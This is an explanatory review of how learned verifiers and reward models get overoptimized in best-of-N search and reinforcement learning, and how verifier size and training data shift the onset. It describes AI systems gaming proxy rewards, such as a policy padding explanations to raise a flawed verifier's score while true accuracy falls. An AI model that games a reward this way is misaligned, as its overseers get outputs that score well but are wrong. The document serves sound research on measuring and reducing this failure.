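# How Verifier Size and Training Data Affect the Onset of Overoptimization

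## What does it mean to overoptimize a learned verifier?

A language model that gets a math problem wrong on its first attempt will often get it right at least once in a hundred attempts. The extra attempts only help if there is a way to pick out a correct one. A learned verifier is a model trained on labeled solutions to do this by scoring how likely a new solution is to be correct. Developers use the score either to choose among finished solutions or as the reward when they train the generator, the model that writes the solutions.

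Optimizing against a learned verifier maximizes a proxy score, but the goal is a high true score. The proxy score is the number the verifier reports, and the true score is the correctness that number stands in for. The two agree often enough to make the verifier useful. But searching for the highest-scoring solutions also finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores too high, and past some point these can displace the right ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is the regime in which further increases in the proxy score lower the true score. Its onset is the amount of optimization pressure at which the true score peaks.

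### How verifiers learn, and how they score

The simplest kind is the outcome verifier, which learns from one label per solution. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one for grade-school arithmetic problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator, labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second language model to predict the label. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning therefore counts as correct. The verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses the last token's prediction from this type of verifier as the score for the whole solution.

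Lightman and colleagues also trained a process verifier, which learns from labels on individual steps. They had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process verifier scores each step, so the step scores have to be combined into one score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which gives the verifier's estimate of the probability that every step is right. Multiplying slightly penalizes longer solutions, even when their steps score just as well. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty, but the choice hardly mattered in their tests (78.2% of problems solved with the product, 77.6% with the minimum).

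How step scores are combined matters more when the step labels come from a cheaper source than human labelers. Many developers have the generator finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a score learned from these "Monte Carlo" labels is a forecast of whether the final answer will be right. These forecasts overlap, so multiplying them makes little sense, and the last step's score works better. Because the step labels still depend on final answers, these verifiers can reward flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, as outcome verifiers do.

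Some newer verifiers, such as those trained in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), write out an argument before they give a verdict. They still produce a score that a search can exploit.

A learned verifier is a kind of reward model, which is a model trained to predict a preference or quality score. The familiar kind predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, while verifiers are usually trained to classify responses as correct or incorrect, as *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes. Math problems come with answer keys, so researchers can measure final-answer accuracy at almost no cost. Measuring true preference requires paying for more human judgments, and Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using the output of a large "gold" reward model as the true score.

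The opposite extreme is an exact checker, such as a proof checker, a program that tests every line of a formal proof against the rules of logic. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes it as an oracle, meaning that any proof it passes is valid, however long the search that found it. A learned verifier offers no such guarantee. For example, a language model trained to grade natural-language proofs, like the one described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), can pass a bad proof.

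*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) defines two rates that describe how an imperfect verifier errs. The true positive rate is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and the false positive rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A learned verifier outputs a number, so both rates depend on the acceptance threshold the user sets. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as that threshold changes.

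### Two ways to apply pressure

Best-of-N is the simpler way to optimize against a verifier. The generator writes N solutions, the verifier scores them, and the user keeps the top one. Gao and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N=10, the top answer was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With N=100, it was an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With N=30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold score for a single question fluctuates like this, so the peak that defines the onset shows up clearly only in an average over many questions.

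Researchers often express the pressure as KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized output distribution has moved from the original one. It is the average, over the outputs of the optimized system, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

If we rank everything the generator might write by verifier score, each solution has a position u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. One random sample is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of N samples lands at u with density N·u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which selection changes that solution's probability. Averaged over best-of-N samples, the logarithm of this factor is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, so the result is log N − (N−1)/N.

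| N | KL in nats | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long solutions, which a generator rarely writes twice word for word.

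The other way to apply pressure is reinforcement learning. The generator, called the policy here, writes solutions, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and can make a solution at most N times more likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update builds on the last, so the policy can drift toward solutions that the original generator would almost never have written and that are absent from the verifier's training data.

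Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach the peak and to pass it. They advise against using KL to compare the two methods. A policy can change in ways that don't affect the score, and those changes increase the divergence without putting more pressure on the verifier.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Papers on imperfect verifiers report several kinds of disappointment, often in similar language. Only one of them is overoptimization as defined above.

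A learned verifier is overoptimized, in the strict sense, when true accuracy peaks and then falls as it selects from more samples. Cobbe and colleagues saw this with arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then declined. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, reproduced the pattern in a toy setting where the generator produces short programs from six operations. Their learned verifier is deliberately shallow, a regression on which operations appear and in what pairs. The true score of its picks began at 0.079 with one sample, peaked near N=512 and fell to 0.104 at N=2,048, while the proxy score rose throughout. Selecting programs by running them reached 0.83. The learned verifier's picks still had a higher true score at N=2,048 than with one sample, so a user well past the onset can be better off than one who never searched.

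Reinforcement learning can do worse than that. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used verifiers with known flaws to train a model to explain access-control decisions, and separately scored every output with an exact checker. One verifier did not penalize irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to pad its explanations. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, below its starting point, as the proxy score reached 0.94. Most of these verifiers were hand-built, so the result shows what a given flaw can do, but not how often learned verifiers have it.

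**True accuracy levels off.** Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of being correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, independently each time. The user submits a random accepted attempt. Each attempt has a 27% chance of being correct and accepted and a 7% chance of being wrong and accepted, so about 79% of accepted attempts are correct. Accuracy is 27% with one sample, about 69% with five and 79% with twenty, and stays at 79% even with a million. Stroebl and colleagues make this argument about programs that pass incomplete unit tests, since more sampling can't lower the tests' false positive rate.

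Their paper also reports that the best number of attempts is often below ten when they penalize each wrong program submitted. The curve that bends down there is benefit minus penalties, so the low optimum is not an early onset of overoptimization.

Training can also stall because the model has already reached the verifier's maximum score. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' verifiers checked only whether the decision was right. The model earned full marks almost at once, and 137 of the 150 training steps carried no learning signal. The true score changed only slightly, to 0.714. The proxy score had also stopped rising, so there was little pressure left to overoptimize.

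**True accuracy keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score.** Random noise in the verifier is enough to cause this. Reddy and Karmakar analyze the case where proxy and true scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. In standardized units, the expected true score of the best-of-N pick is then ρ times its expected proxy score. With ρ=0.5, the user gets half the gain of a perfect verifier at any N. The gap between the proxy and true scores keeps widening as N grows, but the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues derive much the same result for a proxy that equals the true score plus independent noise. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization. For the true score to fall, the verifier must make other kinds of errors, such as errors that get worse on the unusual solutions that heavy search finds.

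**True accuracy falls behind a baseline.** The baseline is usually majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the samples and needs no verifier. A variant weights the votes by verifier score. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), best-of-N with 128 samples trails weighted voting by more than 10 points. This result favors voting, but a comparison at a single N can't show whether best-of-N accuracy had started to fall from its peak.

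Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared plain repeated sampling with a search in which the verifier prunes partial solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples. In one of their comparisons, guided search began more than 20 points ahead, no longer led at 16 samples, and was about 5 points behind at 32. Guided search kept improving as samples were added, but repeated sampling improved faster. Coverage is a generous measure for repeated sampling, because someone would still have to find the correct solution among the samples.

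The range of an experiment limits which of these outcomes it can detect. When Reddy and Karmakar moved to a richer space of about ten billion programs, the true score no longer fell but flattened out, up to the largest N they tried, 4,096. The score could have reached a ceiling, or it could have peaked and would fall at a larger N.

### Measuring the onset

Researchers report the onset in samples, nats of KL divergence or training steps, and the choice changes how large a delay looks. If one verifier's peak is at N=100 and a better one's is at N=400, the onset moves by a factor of four in samples, but only from 3.6 to 5.0 nats in KL, an increase of 38%. On the square-root-of-KL axis that Gao and colleagues use in their plots, the increase is 18%. The percentage also depends on the starting point. A fourfold delay from N=10,000 to N=40,000 increases the KL by only 17%.

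In reinforcement learning, the distortion is in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a policy that trains twice as long as another before its peak appears, by KL, to have moved about four times as far.

N tracks the computing used by the search, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. KL gives a common scale for comparing runs that use the same method. Steps are the easiest to record but the hardest to compare across setups, because a step's size depends on the learning rate and other settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) held those settings fixed and changed only the grader, in each case a general-purpose language model applying a written rubric. With the weaker grader, performance on an outside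 medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, performance was still rising at the final checkpoint. The stronger grader's onset is therefore later, but the run ended before reaching it, so the length of the delay is unknown.

A larger verifier, or one trained on more labels, could help in two ways. It could delay the onset of overoptimization, and the size of that delay needs to be measured on a stated scale. It could also make the decline after the onset shallower or remove it. The second effect matters if search and training keep getting cheaper, because enough extra optimization pressure will still lead to the same decline if a better verifier only delays the onset.

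## What did the first experiments with math verifiers show?

The peak at about 400 samples comes from the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to write 8,500 problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They used 7,500 for training and kept 1,000 for testing.

As a baseline, the team finetuned GPT-3, meaning they trained it further on the written solutions, and graded one attempt per test problem. Extrapolating across model sizes, they estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test problems this way, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion (175B).

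Verification did much better. The team finetuned a generator for only two epochs, or passes through the training problems. Longer training made its single attempts more accurate but its solutions too similar, so 100 tries produced a correct solution to fewer problems. The verifier started as a copy of the generator and trained for one epoch on about 750,000 labeled solutions, 100 per training problem. Training it on ordinary text prediction as well made it better at judging solutions. On the test problems, the team used best-of-N with N=100.

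With the full training set, a 6B generator and a 6B verifier together slightly outperformed the finetuned 175B model. OpenAI equated this gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. It also gave some of the problems to a small sample of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%. OpenAI's system scored 55% on the same problems, nearly twice the accuracy of a finetuned GPT-3.

### The peak at 400 samples

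Cobbe and colleagues tried sample counts other than 100 with the 6B verifier and found that accuracy peaked at 400. They attributed the decline beyond that to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

"Adversarial" is a slightly misleading word, since the generator produces such solutions by chance and the search then selects them. Suppose that, for some problem, one in 1,000 of the generator's samples is a wrong solution that the verifier ranks above all the correct ones. A search over 100 samples has about a 10% chance of including at least one of these. The chance rises to 33% with 400 samples and 96% with 3,200. The search usually finds a good correct solution with far fewer samples, so beyond some point extra samples mostly add risk.

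The researchers inferred this explanation from the shape of the curve. It is plausible because they trained the verifier on 100 solutions per problem and then searched over many more, which could turn up mistakes that were rare or absent in the training data. They also published an example of a wrong solution that fooled a 175B verifier. In a problem about jewel prices, the solution subtracts 400 from the price of the diamond jewel instead of the gold one, but otherwise reads like a competent answer.

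Their remedy was to let several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 samples, the best results came from letting only the top 3 to 5 vote. With 3,200 samples, the best number was about 30, so the best share of samples to include fell from 3–5% to about 1%. Under best-of-N, a wrong solution with the highest score always wins. In a vote among 30 solutions, it loses unless other highly ranked solutions share its answer. Voting changes how the scores are used but not the verifier itself, so these results don't show whether accuracy would have peaked at a larger number of samples with a better verifier.

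The decline also appears with newer models. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers built on models of 3B to 8B parameters, with N from 1 to 512. With one of their outcome verifiers, built on Llama3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.0% on GSM8K between 128 and 512 samples, but fell from 41.5% to 40.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. An outcome verifier built on Qwen2.5-7B had a larger drop, from 43.6% to 41.3%, on Gaokao2023, a test set from outside its training data. These changes are small and averaged over five random seeds. Still, the Llama verifier's results improved on one set of problems and worsened on another with the same generator, which suggests that the onset depends on the problems as well as on the verifier.

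Yu and colleagues found something similar when a verifier guided the search through partial solutions. Generating more candidates for the verifier to choose from did not help and sometimes hurt. Guided search also lost more of its advantage over plain repeated sampling on difficult problems and on problems unlike the training data.

### Size and data at 100 samples

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the size of the models and the number of training problems. People often cite these results first when they argue that verifiers are harder to exploit if they are larger or trained on more data.

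Verification gave a large boost over finetuning when there were enough training problems, but no benefit when there were few. The paper attributes this to verifiers overfitting to the correct final answers. All the correct solutions to a training problem share the same answer, so a verifier that memorizes the answer can label them perfectly without checking any reasoning. With a small dataset, the model learns this shortcut, which doesn't help on new problems, faster than it learns what good reasoning looks like.

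The 175B verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6B verifiers to overtake the finetuning baseline. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifier size, because the generator and verifier were the same size by default. The 175B verifier therefore scored solutions from a 175B generator, and it was compared with a 175B baseline. The 175B verification curve also comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average three.

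The data result has a similar problem. The recipe first finetunes the generator on the training problems, so using fewer problems means less training data for the generator as well as fewer labels for the verifier. The experiment shows that the whole system needs enough data, but not how much of that need is due to the verifier.

A separate experiment compared two kinds of outcome verifier. A solution-level verifier predicts correctness once, at the end of the solution, while a token-level verifier predicts it after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up better. It was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had already begun to overfit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, largely closed the gap by reducing the solution-level verifier's overfitting.

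This overfitting is different from overoptimization. A verifier overfits during training, when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new problems. Overoptimization happens afterward, when someone searches too hard against the finished verifier. A verifier that overfits less may well be harder to overoptimize, but the team compared the two designs as training progressed, and testing this would require comparing them across values of N.

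Finally, the team varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Because small verifiers worked so well, the team suspected that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. If so, a heavy search would have many verifier errors to exploit, though this doesn't settle whether a stronger generator would exploit them sooner.

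Two years later, another experiment on GSM8K reversed this result. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) trained three sizes of generator and three sizes of verifier, and tested every pairing with 48 samples per problem.

| Generator size | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 68.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 350M | 68.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.3B | 71.7% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

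Here the small generator with the large verifier reached 76.1%, against 71.7% for the large generator with the small verifier. A larger generator probably added little because the generators were already close in accuracy. Liu and colleagues had trained them on 12.3 million synthetic problems written by GPT-3.5, and on a single attempt the smallest solved 63.1% and the largest 68.2%. The largest pair also scored above 80%, which Cobbe and colleagues had thought might take 10^16 parameters.

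The relative value of generator size and verifier size depends on the setup. For every generator in this grid, the 1.3B verifier beat the smaller ones, which is decent evidence that a large enough increase in verifier size improves selection at N=48.

### Accuracy at a fixed N and the position of the peak

Cobbe and colleagues did not measure how verifier size or training data affects the onset of overoptimization. They increased the number of samples per problem past the performance peak, at 400, only for the 6B verifier, so they had no peak for another size or amount of data to compare it with. Their size and data results use 100 samples per problem. One dropout experiment used 300 solutions per problem in both training and testing, which is also below 400.

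It is tempting to assume that a verifier with higher accuracy at N=100 will also hold up longer. It might, but the first fact doesn't imply the second. Consider a problem on which 30% of the generator's solutions are correct, and two verifiers, A and B, that each sort solutions into three score groups. Out of every 10,000 solutions:

- A gives the top score to 2, both wrong, and the middle score to 300, of which 270 are correct.
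- B gives the top score to 1, which is wrong, and the middle score to 100, of which 90 are correct.

All other solutions get the low score. Best-of-N picks at random from the highest group that contains any of the N samples.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for this situation. Number the groups from the lowest up, and let R_b be the chance that a single sample lands in group b or below, with R_0 = 0. The chance that all N samples land there is R_b^N. The chance that group b is the highest one occupied is therefore R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N, and

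accuracy = the sum over groups of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × (share of group b that is correct).

At N=100, verifier A has a 2.0% chance of picking a top-scoring wrong solution, a 93.4% chance of picking from the middle group, and a 4.7% chance of picking from the low group because every sample is in it. The middle group is 90% correct and the low group about 28% correct, so A's accuracy is 0.934 × 0.90 + 0.047 × 0.28, or about 85%.

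| N | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 85% | 67% |
| 150 | 87% (peak) | 75% |
| 420 | 83% | 85% (peak) |
| 1,000 | 74% | 81% |

At N=100, both verifiers are still improving and A is 18 points ahead, which makes it the right choice for anyone who never plans to use more samples. But A peaks at about 150 samples and B at about 420, and by 1,000 samples B is clearly better.

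A does well at N=100 because it gives the middle score to three times as many solutions as B does, so a modest search almost always finds one. Its performance peaks early partly because it ranks two wrong solutions in 10,000 above everything else. At N=100, these appear in only 2% of searches, compared with 1% for B, which has one such solution in 10,000. On a benchmark, A's advantages would hide a difference that small.

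A late peak does not prove that a verifier is good either, so comparing two verifiers properly requires the whole curve for each. If B gave its top score to two wrong solutions, as A does, it would still peak at about 350 samples, well after A. But its accuracy at 1,000 samples would drop to 74%, the same as A's. B would peak later only because it takes longer to find the good solutions.

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this point. For a single question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on how often the generator is right and on the verifier's ROC curve. With two samples, the only relevant property of the curve is the total area under it. With very many samples, accuracy depends on the curve's slope at its starting point, where the threshold is so strict that only the highest-scoring solutions pass. This slope can be shallow even when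 the area is large.

They also proved that accuracy on a question can fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that some higher-scoring solutions are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones. This is true of both A and B, because their top-scoring solutions are all wrong.

Dorner and colleagues showed that a verifier's accuracy with few samples does not determine its accuracy with many. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of samples, such as 100, there is a second verifier that matches it as closely as you like up to 100 samples and then climbs to perfect accuracy, and a third that matches it just as closely and then falls to zero. Real verifiers are unlikely to be so extreme, but Dorner and colleagues saw a mild case on GSM8K when they prompted two general-purpose models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, to grade solutions written by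 a smaller model. Despite the eightfold difference in size, accuracy was the same with either grader when there were few samples, and a noticeable gap opened only as the number of samples grew.

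## How does the size of the verifier change the onset?

Testing whether size changes the onset requires optimizing against models of several sizes on the same task until performance peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, a year after the first arithmetic verifiers. They used reward models trained on preferences, whereas verifiers are trained on correctness. Their curves are still the main measured evidence, so it matters how they obtained them and how far the results apply to verifiers.

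### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took their true scores from a gold reward model with 6B parameters, which came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. A 1.2B policy generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, and the team always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out 10,000.

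They then trained proxy reward models with 3M to 3B parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, and optimized the same policy against each, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. Two even smaller proxies barely beat chance and did not fit the trend, so the team excluded them. Any size trend therefore starts only once a model is big enough to have learned something about the preferences.

The team shifted the scores so that the unoptimized policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation better than the unoptimized policy's average answer.

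### Two formulas for the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the true score:

- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. For best-of-N, a is the initial slope and b controls how quickly the curve bends down. The team tried several formulas and kept the ones that fit, so neither comes from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula is infinitely steep at d = 0, which can't be right, and the paper says it probably fails there. Versions with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

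Theory gives a reason to expect a straight line in d at the start. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the original can gain more than σ√(2K). This limit comes from bounding the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then choosing the t that minimizes the bound. With σ = 1, the limit is about 1.41·d. Perfect selection would roughly follow that line, and a measures how much of its slope an imperfect proxy achieves.

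Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in a to noise in the proxy, which makes selection partly a matter of luck. They attribute most of b to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores become less reliable. On this reading, b measures robustness. Under both methods, b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. For best-of-N, a also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit every proxy, so only b varied with size. The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in size changed a coefficient by about the same amount.

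The best-of-N formula also predicted new data well. The team chose it when they had data only up to N=1,000, then tested it by running the search to N=60,000. This increased the number of samples 60-fold but d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The test also extrapolated only to more optimization pressure, not to larger reward models.

### Where the peaks lie

Both onsets follow from the formulas. For best-of-N, the true score is a·d − b·d². Its slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at

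d = a/(2b).

Putting this back into the formula gives a²/(2b) − a²/(4b), so the peak's height is a²/(4b). (One of the paper's captions gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is where the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope of a·d − b·d·log d is a − b·log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b times d.

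For both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the peak's location depends only on the ratio of a to b. Under reinforcement learning, a is the same for every proxy, so a lower b means a later peak. For best-of-N, the peak moves later as long as a doesn't shrink faster than b. Gao and colleagues mention that the KL divergence at the peak shifts substantially with reward-model size.

The paper plots the coefficients without listing their values, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose two reward models used with best-of-N both have a = 1, while b is 0.25 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger. The peak is at d = 2 (4 nats, or about 150 samples) for the smaller model and d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples) for the larger. The height of the peak rises from 1.00 to 1.25.

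| N | True score, b = 0.25 | True score, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 0.94 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

So a 20% reduction in b delays the onset ninefold in samples but raises the best achievable score by only 25%. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the delay. At 150 samples, where the smaller model peaks, the larger one already scores 1.20. Drawing nine times as many samples to reach its own peak adds only 0.05. The larger model's higher scores at the same number of samples therefore matter much more than its later peak to a developer choosing between the two, unless something forces the search to be very large.

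The table also shows why onsets are hard to measure. The curve is almost flat near its peak. The smaller model stays within 1% of its best score from about 70 to 340 samples, so a little measurement noise could put the apparent peak anywhere in that range.

Reinforcement learning can be more sensitive to b because the ratio a/b sits inside an exponential. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.50 to 0.40, also a 20% reduction, moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5, or from about 7 to 20 nats, and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to training steps, so the peak comes after about 65% more steps.

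### Why b cannot keep falling to zero

A falling logarithmic trend is a straight line on a logarithmic size axis, so it eventually crosses zero. If b is 0.30 for a 3M-parameter model and drops by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in size, it is 0.15 at 3B parameters, zero at 3 trillion, and negative after that. When b is zero, the best-of-N formula has no peak and the true score rises without limit, and when b is negative, the rise accelerates.

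Neither accelerating nor steady growth can continue indefinitely. Accelerating growth would eventually exceed the σ√(2K) limit. Steady growth conflicts with another result from Aouad and colleagues, who prove in a simplified model of preference learning that a fixed number of comparisons caps the gain, whatever model learns from them. A larger network can make better use of 90,000 comparisons but can't extract information they don't contain. The fall in b must therefore slow at some size, but a sweep that ends at 3B doesn't show where.

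The synthetic setup may also make large proxies look better than they are. The gold model is itself a GPT-3 reward model, so a big enough proxy of the same design might learn to imitate it closely, including its mistakes. A proxy would not have this advantage if it were judged by humans or by mathematical correctness. Gao and colleagues warn that results from synthetic labels might not transfer, because reward models resemble one another. They also advise caution about extrapolating from their systems, which could not deliberately manipulate the proxy, to more capable ones that could.

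Even a trend that held exactly would poorly predict the number of samples at which the onset occurs. The peak N is roughly exp(1 + a²/(4b²)), which grows very rapidly as b shrinks. With a = 1, the peak is at about 200 billion samples for b = 0.10 but about 2.5 billion for b = 0.11, so a 10% error in b changes the prediction by a factor of nearly 80.

### Later size sweeps on reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the best-of-N size sweep with open models from the Pythia family, 46,000 comparisons and a different gold model, and found a similar trend over five random seeds. But the team had to flip 25% of the labels to make overoptimization easy to see. With clean labels, they couldn't search hard enough to see it clearly, and the peak may have been beyond the largest N they could run.

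Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They studied how the peak true score grows with the number of comparisons, and the same form of curve fit well at all three proxy sizes. But they show how the true score changes with the number of samples only for the 0.6B proxies, so we can't tell from their results whether the 4B proxies peaked later.

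The newest sweep has a different limitation, which is that its runs may have been too short to show the onset. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4B policy to write stories using judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters. Larger judges generally led to better stories, as rated by a 32B gold model. With judges that gave a verdict without writing out reasoning, the policy's rating peaked at step 420 for the 4B judge, 460 for the 8B judge and 430 for the 14B judge. The main runs lasted only about 460 steps, so these may not be true peaks. The sweep is good evidence that larger judges improve the policy's stories, but it gives almost no evidence about how judge size affects when overoptimization begins.

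### Does the same hold for correctness?

The gold reward formulas can't describe accuracy without changes. A gold reward score can fall indefinitely, and the best-of-N formula eventually gives negative values, but accuracy can't go below zero. At most, the best-of-N formula could describe accuracy around its peak.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from correctness directly. Best-of-N succeeds on a problem when the highest-scoring correct solution beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the verifier's scores for correct solutions are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those for wrong solutions with μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n such scores is around μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct solutions score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, the correct side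 leads at first and the wrong side catches up when

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

By then right and wrong picks are about equally common, so accuracy has already peaked. The formula gives the scale of the onset but not its exact position.

As in the best-of-N result above, the number of samples at the crossover grows as the exponential of a squared ratio, here the gap between the means divided by the difference in standard deviations. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.30, the crossover is at about 260 samples. Widening the gap between the means to 1.2, or narrowing the difference in standard deviations to 0.25, moves it to about 3,000. If a larger verifier improves either quantity modestly, the onset should therefore move to a much larger N. Yano and colleagues don't relate either quantity to the verifier's size, so testing this prediction requires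 an experiment that varies size and N together.

The closest such experiment is in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The verifier is a language model that plans a list of checks, works through them using a Python interpreter, and gives a verdict of true or false. It does this once forward from the problem and once backward from the answer. The score is the average probability it gives to "true". A 7B generator wrote 128 solutions per problem, and every verifier chose from the same pool. The 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B columns below compare verifiers of different sizes from the Qwen3 family. The last column shows a 4B model given a single ordinary grading prompt.

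| Test set and N | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, N=32 | 59.8% | 64.8% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500, N=64 | 63.2% | 67.4% | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, N=128 | 62.2% | 68.0% | 79.0% | 72.4% |
| Gaokao2023, N=32 | 43.9% | 46.5% | 54.5% | 52.2% |
| Gaokao2023, N=64 | 44.9% | 49.4% | 55.1% | 51.4% |
| Gaokao2023, N=128 | 43.1% | 48.3% | 57.4% | 51.9% |

At every N, accuracy increases with verifier size. From 64 to 128 samples, the 0.6B verifier gets worse on both sets, the 1.7B verifier gets worse on one, and the 4B verifier improves on both. This pattern is consistent with overoptimization starting at a lower N for smaller verifiers.

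The drops are too small to establish an onset. Going from 64 to 128 samples, the 0.6B verifier had a net loss of 5 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and 7 of the 385 in Gaokao2023. Doubling the samples changes its pick on about half of the problems, since the best of the 128 is equally likely to be in either half of the pool. Some of these changes turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If 80 of the 885 answers switched between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 9 in either direction, so a net loss of 12 is unremarkable. If around 10% of answers switch, detecting a one-point drop at two standard deviations would take about 4,000 problems.

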